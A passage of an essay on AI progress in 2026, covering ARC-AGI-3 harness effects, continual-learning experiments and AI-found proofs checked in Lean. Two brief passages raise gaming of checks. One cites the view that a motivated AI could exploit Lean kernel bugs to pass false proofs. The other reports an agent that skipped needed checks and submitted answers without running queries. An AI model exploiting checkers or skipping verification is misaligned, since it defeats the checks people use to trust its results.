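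But memory alone was not enough. GPT-5.6 Sol had both settings in July and still scored only 38.3% on the public games. In the standard harness, OpenAI's leaderboard score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, an eightfold improvement that the adapter cannot explain. ARC Prize does not specify on its Astra page whether the standard harness changed between July and September. TNW points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effects of a better model and a better harness.

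The next table adds the December results that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports. A dash means that these sources give no score.

| Model | Standard harness | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, leaderboard | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

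How much the harness contributes to a score varies by model. Gemini 4 Argon gains 48 points from its adapter, and GPT-6.2 Astra gains 30. Models score higher on the standard harness when they write good notes to themselves, and some models may be better at this than others. As models improve at writing these notes, they need the adapter less.

Other general-purpose harnesses have had similar effects. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes one that keeps a log file of events, which the model can consult before planning its next actions. The model, Claude Opus 5, had an official score of 30.2%. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for papers in the 2026 competition with a related method, in which the model uses code to search a complete record of the game.

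The comparison with people is even less equal when the model can use code. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with the screen. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize regards these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. But Astra devised those tools itself during the game, so it deserves much of the credit if we judge by who decides how to use a tool.

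### How unfamiliar the games still are

The critics' best remaining argument is that Claude Opus 5 may have practiced on similar games, since Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. A company could train a model on thousands of such games without copying any hidden ones, rewarding it for exploring and recovering from mistakes. The model would then start the test with a great deal of relevant experience. Chollet's definition takes into account how much experience a system needed to acquire a skill, but the score counts only the actions it takes during the test.

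Some evidence of this comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games kept by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Claude Fable 5, although on ARC-AGI-3 it was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models, which scored around 20%. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, but the data Anthropic used can't be determined from the test. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning.

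Both explanations may be partly right. People also bring experience to these games, since most have played video games and know that a key probably opens a door. The Witness result calls into question how far the skill extends beyond games of this type. Astra's score of 99.9% on hidden games still rules out that it was recalling solutions, because it had to learn each game's rules by playing.

### The 2026 competition

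The leaderboard covers commercial models of any size. In the yearly competition on the data science site Kaggle, entrants face strict limits on computation and must publish their solutions to win a prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a 2026 target of 85% on private tasks.

On 4 December ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed it. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the 2025 winner. Chen built the system with help from Simon Frieder, the founder of the non-profit Fields Model Initiative in Vienna. According to the initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the system used open-source AI without internet access and worked out each puzzle's rule from a few examples. The release does not identify the type of network, so the result alone is not evidence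 for or against transformers.

Related work shows more clearly what transformers can do with the grids. Leading entries in 2024 and 2025 used test-time training, in which a program adjusts a network's weights using a puzzle's example pairs before the network answers that puzzle. Two or three pairs are very little to learn from, so the program makes more by rotating the grids and swapping colours. Entrants also build on one another's systems. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on training open models for ARC-AGI-2, credits the weights and code of NVARC, the 2025 winner, and of the Qwen language models.

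Cognizant's researchers trained a transformer from scratch on only ARC data. It has 75 million weights and a vocabulary of 14 tokens, ten for the colours and four to mark where rows and grids begin and end. An ordinary language model receives a grid as one long line, which obscures which cells are vertical neighbours, so the Cognizant model also receives each cell's row and column. It also learned to predict four tokens at a time, which raised its score on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks from about 70% to 76%.

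To answer a puzzle, the system rotates and recolours it in several ways, solves each version, and reverses the changes. It discards answers that break a relationship found in all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between the sizes of the two grids. It then ranks the rest by the probability the network gives them across the versions. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip.

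This result counts against the view that the transformer design itself prevents a network from solving such puzzles. It also weakens the puzzles as a measure of general intelligence. A network that can do nothing except fill in coloured grids scored about as well on the public tasks as o3 had on the semi-private ones. On ARC-AGI-2 it managed only about 17%, although Faisal mentions another small model trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. (Small recurrent networks have also done well on these grids.)

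Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested a program that has no neural network and searches for short rules that reproduce the example grids. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at a tiny fraction of a cent per task. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, and Case and Danger conclude that the two approaches work better together than separately. The winning score in December was nearly three times as high, so explicit search for rules has yet to show an advantage over the best entries.

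Tufa Labs won the separate competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, and Chen came 1.4 points behind. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. An earlier Tufa Labs entry that year, The Duck, used Qwen 3.6, an open language model with 27 billion weights, which played by writing Python code. According to ARC Prize, The Duck's harness was deliberately simple and deleted the oldest messages to make room for new ones, much as the official harness had done in July. The team reported that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images, and that hand-made tools made performance worse.

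### Why ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI. It called Astra's result a major milestone but repeated the warning. The games have a narrow scope and a fixed format. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal. Much of the work people do has neither property. A manager who has to improve a failing department must first decide what improvement would mean, and cannot start over if the first plan makes things worse.

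Chollet's definition is another reason, because it covers any skill a human can acquire, while these games require only basic knowledge that everyone has. The games also test learning within a single game, without testing whether it lasts from one task to the next.

ARC Prize makes a harder test whenever a model passes the last one, so a critic could object that no score would ever satisfy it. The foundation says the series is meant to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. That is a reasonable way to direct research, but it means the existence of a harder test is little evidence of how wide the gap is. The gap has narrowed. The claim that language models cannot work out rules they have never seen was plausible when GPT-4o scored 5%, but it is no longer tenable for puzzles and games of this kind.

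The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.

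## Learning and remembering after training

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game by playing it, but if it played the game again a week later without a record of the first attempt, it would have to start over. Similarly, a model working for a company may spend a day learning how the company names its files and which client dislikes phone calls, but because its weights stay fixed, it loses this knowledge when its context window is cleared.

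Language models lack continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Some products can recall what a user asked last month without this ability. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the software saves such details in a separate database, which the model can consult like an attached file.

### The case that this matters more than reasoning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of this criticism in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the results five out of ten. He argued that a new human editor might start no better but would notice small things and improve over the months, while the model does not improve.

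Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then writing down what went wrong for the next student to read. No one would learn to play this way, however good the notes. Models do improve within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one and kept rewriting its paragraphs, its suggestions became useful after about four paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. He concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does.

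The researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of this but replied that the difference is one of degree. He thought that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. He also thought that a little extra training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody offered an easy way to do it.

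Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, goes further in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. He argues that the world is too big to teach a system everything in advance. A worker, for example, has to learn the habits of particular colleagues and clients on the job. Sutton also objects that language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an animal acts, observes the consequences and adjusts. Without a goal, he argues, a system cannot tell a good action from a bad one.

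This objection applies most strongly to pretraining. A coding model learns from consequences when it runs its program and a test fails, at least during reinforcement learning. When Patel pointed out that such training had succeeded in mathematics, Sutton answered that working out the consequences of assumptions is different from finding out how the world behaves.

A few months earlier, Sutton had sounded more hopeful about existing methods. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) complained that little or nothing carries over from one conversation to the next, and called for systems that learn from a continuous stream of experience over years. But they thought current technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation for such systems. They also allowed that a system could adapt either by changing its weights or by using feedback in its context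 window, so fixed weights alone would not prevent it from adapting.

### How much data people and models need

A model that learns on the job must also learn from little data, because one job provides limited examples. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. It puts the gap at close to a million times, but that fits only the largest training runs in this range. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 165,000 times the human figure.

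The human figure is a rough calculation and leaves out what people see and feel. Patel answers that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in even less language and are just as intelligent. Another objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. But the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to store a frontier model's weights, which take up terabytes. Evolution may still have supplied a much better learning method.

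Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps a big enough model would close the gap. Patel tests this with a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When developers divide their computation between size and data in the best way, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large without raising the loss. It could then train on about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. By this formula, increasing size alone can't reduce the data needed by a factor of a hundred thousand.

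The same contrast appears in driving. The publication Transformer compares the 50 supervised hours that Florida requires of a learner with the 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven. At 30 miles an hour, a learner would cover 1,500 miles in 50 hours. Waymo's system isn't a language model, and the comparison exaggerates the gap because the system could drive long before its cars had covered 200 million miles.

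The waste may not matter for common tasks because, as Patel points out, a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. It matters more for tasks specific to one workplace, where a model has to learn from a few cases. Models can often do this within a context window, so the most obvious workaround is to keep the relevant text available.

### Keeping experience as text

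*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on six series of related problems, in areas such as software, sales forecasting and poker. In one series, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading names, and may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question. Prices are in cents in one group of tables and in dollars in others, and a model that remembers this needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database is reorganised, and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

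To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. Its gain is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

For example, the database score is the share of the query budget that a system saves. If a system uses 9 of 15 queries without experience and 6 with it, its score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The maximum score is 1, so the score could have risen by at most 0.6, and the gain is 0.2/0.6, or 33%. The table gives average gains over all six series.

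| What carries over to the next problem | What gets lost | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | Nothing, until the window is full | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Notes that the model writes | Whatever it did not write down | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| A history that the harness summarises as it grows | Details missing from the summary | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| The ten stored memories that best match the new step | Anything the search misses | – | 20.2% |

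Notes did worst for both models. A model has to decide what to write before it knows what will matter, and GPT-5.4's notes preserved less than half of the benefit of the full history. Claude Sonnet 4.6's notes still helped it most when the conditions of a task changed and it had to reuse older lessons, but it was slower to take in new information.

The researchers used the coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex for summaries. Claude Code came within the margin of error of the full history and beat it on sales forecasting and the database. Patel had a worse experience with Claude Code in 2025, when it would undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning also made a large difference in ARC-AGI-3.

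In retrieval from past work, a system stores short memories and searches them at each new step. With GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 produced the same gain as the full history, but its overall score was lower because it started from a weaker baseline. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports a larger effect for an agent that stored verdicts on its work and later corrections. With Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as a system that searched a fixed collection of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed, without any change to the model's weights.

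Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in the context window works better than dedicated memory systems. Their figures support this for overall scores but less clearly for gains, where Mem0 and Claude Code came close to the full history. The test also favours the full history because each series has only tens of problems, whereas an assistant that works for years would fill any current window.

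Even the best system captured only a quarter of the available improvement, so losing information can't be the whole difficulty. Models often held on to early mistakes about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. In a series of epidemiological studies, no system learned much, apparently because chance correlations misled them.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that better management of stored memories could fix this without changing the model's weights. It proposes two loops, one that updates what the agent has stored and another that changes how it stores things, depending on the results. The agent would be like a person who learns to take better notes. This doesn't resolve Patel's objection that some skills, like playing the saxophone, can't be captured in notes.

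### Writing experience into the weights

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can teach a model something without putting it into words or taking up space in the context window. Its main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what the model learned earlier.

A network with two weights can show how this happens. It multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, and adds the results. Suppose it has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with both weights equal to 1. It is then trained to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is 0. The new answer is right, but the network now answers 4 instead of 2 when both inputs are 1.

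The weights 3 and −1 would get both questions right. Training on the new example alone doesn't find them, because nothing in it depends on the old answer, but training on both examples together does. A language model also uses the same weights for many tasks, so developers mix old material with new when they update it. This takes more computation, and they have to choose which old material to include.

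Another precaution is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million weights, the addition is the product of two narrow matrices. If each is 32 numbers wide, they have about 262,000 weights in total, or 1.6% as many. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly. While the addition is in use, it can still make the model worse at other things, and Transformer reports that LoRA copes badly with large changes in skill.

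*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of training with keeping past attempts as text. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a set of apps for handling files, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored them before it could learn from them, so any improvement came from earlier tasks.

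They trained the weights in two ways. One, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn one point each, the average is 0.25, so training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing. The other, SDPO, uses a copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher also receives a successful attempt or feedback in its context window, and the model learns to give the same probabilities as the teacher without that help. In effect, the aim is to move a lesson from the context window into the weights.

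| What the model kept from earlier tasks | Code | File apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Successful attempts as text | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Weight changes from GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Weight changes from SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Successful attempts and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

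On average, text alone did much better than GRPO alone. GRPO alone matched it only on the database, which had about twice as many tasks as the other settings. Training may catch up when there are more tasks to learn from, but one setting is too little evidence to tell.

The two methods also changed the model's behaviour differently. With past attempts in its window, the model stopped looking up instructions it had already seen, which saved time. But it also began to skip checks that each new task needed, and on the database it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. GRPO restored much of this checking when combined with text. When splitting an electricity bill, for example, the model submitted straight after sending the payment requests in one attempt with text alone, but read the requests back first in an attempt with both methods.

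The combination beat text alone by only about two percentage points, and it did worse than text alone on the file apps. SDPO made the model considerably worse on those apps, which shows that weight updates can do harm even on closely related tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues wanted to improve the model in one setting, not to study catastrophic forgetting, and they distinguish this from the traditional aim of keeping general abilities while tasks change. A company that trained a model on its own work would need the model to improve at that work and keep its general abilities.

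### Designs that change while they run

Some researchers would rather build learning into the network's normal operation. The test-time training that leading ARC entrants used adjusts the weights for one puzzle at a time, and the GRPO and SDPO experiments extend this to a series of tasks. According to Mirtaheri and colleagues, most earlier versions discard the changes after each input or task, so the network loses what it learned, much as it loses the contents of a context window. If the changes persist, the network can build on them, but it can also lose older skills.

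Titans, a design that Google researchers published in December 2024, keeps the main network frozen and changes only a small memory module beside it. The module updates its weights when the text differs from what it predicts. Suppose it predicts the value 0, the text gives 8, and each update closes half the gap. As the text repeats the value, the prediction moves to 4, then 6, then 7, so familiar information changes the module less and less. Transformer compares this to giving the model a large notebook, which takes far less computation than a huge context window. The module has a fixed size, so it cannot keep every detail, and its contents outlast a session only if someone saves its weights.

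Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, updates different parts of a network at different rates. The fast parts can absorb a new fact quickly, while the slow ones change little and so protect older knowledge. The design is inspired by the brain, where groups of neurons fire together in rhythms of different speeds.

Both designs address the conflict between learning quickly and keeping existing knowledge, but no one has yet shown that either can learn a job over several months. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that changes its weights, though they hope other researchers will add some to the benchmark.

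### Whether the transformer is responsible

A transformer's weights don't have to stay fixed after training. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B kept learning between tasks, and Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA. But companies have good reasons not to let every conversation change a model. According to *Transformer*, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users might make it forget its original training. Sutton himself expects that systems that absorb knowledge from many copies of themselves will have to guard against corruption.

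The difficulty of changing the weights safely is a better candidate for a built-in limit, but it isn't unique to transformers. Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Sutton blames gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights of nearly all neural networks. He argues that it finds weights that solve the current problems, but nothing in it makes new learning affect old knowledge in a good way. Recurrent networks trained by gradient descent have the same problem.

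A transformer has no built-in process for moving lessons from its short-term memory, the context window, into its long-term memory, the weights. The two are roughly like the human brain's hippocampus, which stores new experiences quickly and separately, and its neocortex, which changes slowly. SDPO tries to add such a process, and its results show how hard this can be.

One response is that the transfer may be unnecessary. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, presents this argument before rejecting it. If new employees take six months to become productive, a large enough window could hold those six months. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of eight-hour days come to about two million words, or two to three times what fits into DeepSeek-V4's window. Windows are therefore nearly large enough for work done mostly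 in text. Video would need far more space, and models tend to perform worse with very long texts.

Patel answers that it is impractical to keep a record that grows with every user and every year, and that people benefit from compressing what they learn because it helps them see general patterns. Lessons in one customer's context window also don't help anyone else. He estimates that AI companies spend 30 to 50% of their computation running models for users, and that almost none of the resulting experience improves the models. The argument is convincing for a company that wants one model to learn from millions of jobs, but weaker for a single employer, who may be satisfied with an assistant that keeps good records.

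Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily in 2026, according to the publication Transformer. Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025 that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. With a few weeks of 2026 left, the published experiments fit Patel's expectation better, because the patches help but still leave models learning much less than a good employee does.

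Patel has nevertheless changed his mind about how much this matters for the arrival of superintelligence. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly within a year. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he repeated that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He said GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. He now expects automated AI research to supply the missing abilities. Since an AI that matched experts in every field would presumably have to learn on the job as they do, his forecast for that ability has in effect moved from 2032 to 2030 or earlier.

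## Mathematical proofs, paid work and the need for checkable answers

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, but the best of them failed at more than half of the freelance jobs in a well-known test. A computer can check a proof line by line, but a person has to watch a promotional video to judge whether it is good. If this difference explains the gap, the feedback available for training and correcting the transformer is more of an obstacle than the transformer itself.

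### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that it can. In the flow the proof describes, a vortex tightens and spins ever faster while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

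OpenAI used an unreleased model that it called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It ran many copies of the model as agents that worked on their own and messaged each other. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. The company then put roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem and had a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

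The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem alone. If all 10,000 ran throughout, they worked for a combined total of about a hundred years. Each wrote 13 million tokens on average, far more than a million-token context window can hold, so the harness presumably condensed or discarded older text.

OpenAI's researchers chose the problem after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related one. During the search, they passed key ideas from one group of agents to another. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared this to a bumblebee cross-pollinating, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster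 announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 other problems. The same model had attempted about 4,000, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The average solution took as much computation as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that the researchers mostly used a single prompt telling the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open.

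### What Lean does

Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from basic axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. It comes up with the idea of writing the numbers as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, but gives their sum as 2(m + n). Lean rejects the proof and shows the step where the two sides do not match. The model changes the sum to 2(m + n + 1), and Lean accepts the proof.

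A proof can also cite any theorem in mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people have written in Lean over many years. If a theorem is missing from the library, someone has to prove it in Lean first. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), the mathematician Sang-il Oum said this is why AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that works in Lean, takes so long.

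Lean has two weaknesses as a proof checker. Its kernel can contain bugs, and some past bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws (Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Lean also confirms only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, so people have to check that this statement matches the problem they meant.

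### Propose, check, revise

A checker makes an unreliable model useful because only one attempt has to succeed. If each attempt is right with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that is right 1% of the time needs 459 attempts to reach 99%.

Checking each part of a long argument separately helps far more. Suppose a proof consists of 100 smaller results, or lemmas, and the model proves each one correctly one time in ten. The chance of getting them all right in a single attempt is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. But if a checker tests each lemma, the model can keep those that pass and retry the rest, which takes ten attempts per lemma on average, or about 1,000 in all. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors therefore has little force in mathematics.

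All of this depends on the quality of the checker. If it accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are right, if the model is right half the time | The same, if the model is right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% |
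| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 9% |

A checker that misses one error in ten is good enough for tasks the model usually gets right, but nearly useless for tasks it rarely gets right. Hard problems therefore need a much better checker than easy ones, and such checkers are rare outside mathematics and programming. Choosing the model's most common answer can replace a checker only when that answer is likely to be right.

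Developers use the same loop in training. Dong-A Ilbo reports that Google DeepMind translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean's language and trained AlphaProof on them by reinforcement learning. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, solved a fourth.

Programs other than Lean can also check answers. In AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, a language model writes many candidate solutions as code. The system keeps the best tenth as the basis for the next round and repeats this tens of thousands of times. On 67 problems that involved finding a largest or smallest value, it mostly rediscovered the best known solutions and sometimes improved on them. A program can score such solutions automatically, and a few good ideas are valuable even if most are wrong.

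### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies a limit on the error of a standard formula for counting prime numbers. The formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498, so the error is about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which is 1,000 here. Riemann's original conjecture was that all the points of a certain kind where a function called zeta equals zero lie on a single line.

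On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with an internal version of Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts the work at about six weeks. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* summarises Alpöge's own timeline, which runs from OpenAI's release on 6 October to 16 November.

The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge substituted a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Claude's answer was √X transformations for a sum over the numbers up to X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote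 that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, roughly eight times the size of mathlib. The Lean and mathlib communities certified it a day later. Their checks addressed both of Lean's weaknesses. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

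The communities also ran the proof through several separately written checkers, in case the kernel had bugs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

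Aaronson noted on the day of the announcement that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. The checker has established that the hypothesis is true, but not why, and he expects mathematicians to need years to explain and rebuild the ideas for themselves.

### How much the people contributed

Gary Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after its release, but thinks current AI could not have found it alone (Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*). A brilliant mathematician with expertise in AI guided the work throughout. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University similarly compared the work to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

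Alpöge's account supports them on this proof. He decided which two ideas to combine and found the setting for combining them before Claude took the lead. Other results in 2026 needed less human help. In August, Anthropic staff asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It did not succeed, but in trying it obtained a new result about how many of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself check its work, while the people in charge did little more than tell it to "keep going".

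| Result in 2026 | What people did during the search | Part played by Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | Set the task and encouraged the model | Claude and a staff member translated the result, while two mathematicians examined it |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Chose the problem and carried ideas between groups of agents | A model translated the finished proof |
| 372 open problems, October | Mostly wrote a single prompt | 127 solutions came with formal code |
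| Riemann hypothesis, November | Directed the search for about six weeks | Alpöge released the proof only in Lean |

Expert direction mattered most for the most famous problem and much less for the others. Marcus is therefore right about the Riemann hypothesis, but new mathematics does not always require human guidance. People did choose all of these problems, and mathematicians had already made the questions precise.

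In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the procedure behind the October results, the model's architecture or the failure rate. He wrote that the results could be a legitimate step towards AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". The overall success rate is clearer than he suggests, since 372 out of 4,000 is about 9%. But OpenAI has not published a list of the problems the model failed to solve, which would show much more about its weaknesses. The undisclosed architecture also matters for any judgement about transformers, because outsiders can only assume that the model is one.

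### Whether the methods carry over

Marcus's main argument in November was that Lean, a special-purpose symbolic system, and mathlib, a vast library made for mathematics, would be of little use in biology, business or robotics. Formal verification is straightforward in mathematics but hard elsewhere. In 2024 he predicted that methods based on it would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have.

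He compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, over Garry Kasparov, which led to little beyond chess. This comparison is weaker because Deep Blue was built to play one game, whereas the model behind the October results worked in algebra, geometry, probability and logic, mostly from the same prompt.

Lean also seems to have contributed less to the discoveries than Marcus suggests. In the Navier–Stokes work, the agents had finished their proof before another model translated it into Lean. About two thirds of the October solutions came without formal code. By the time Mowshowitz wrote about them, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its 722 manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. That was only a few days after the release, and many of the papers run to over 100 pages, so more errors may be found. Still, the record suggests that a model can often find correct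 proofs without a formal checker.

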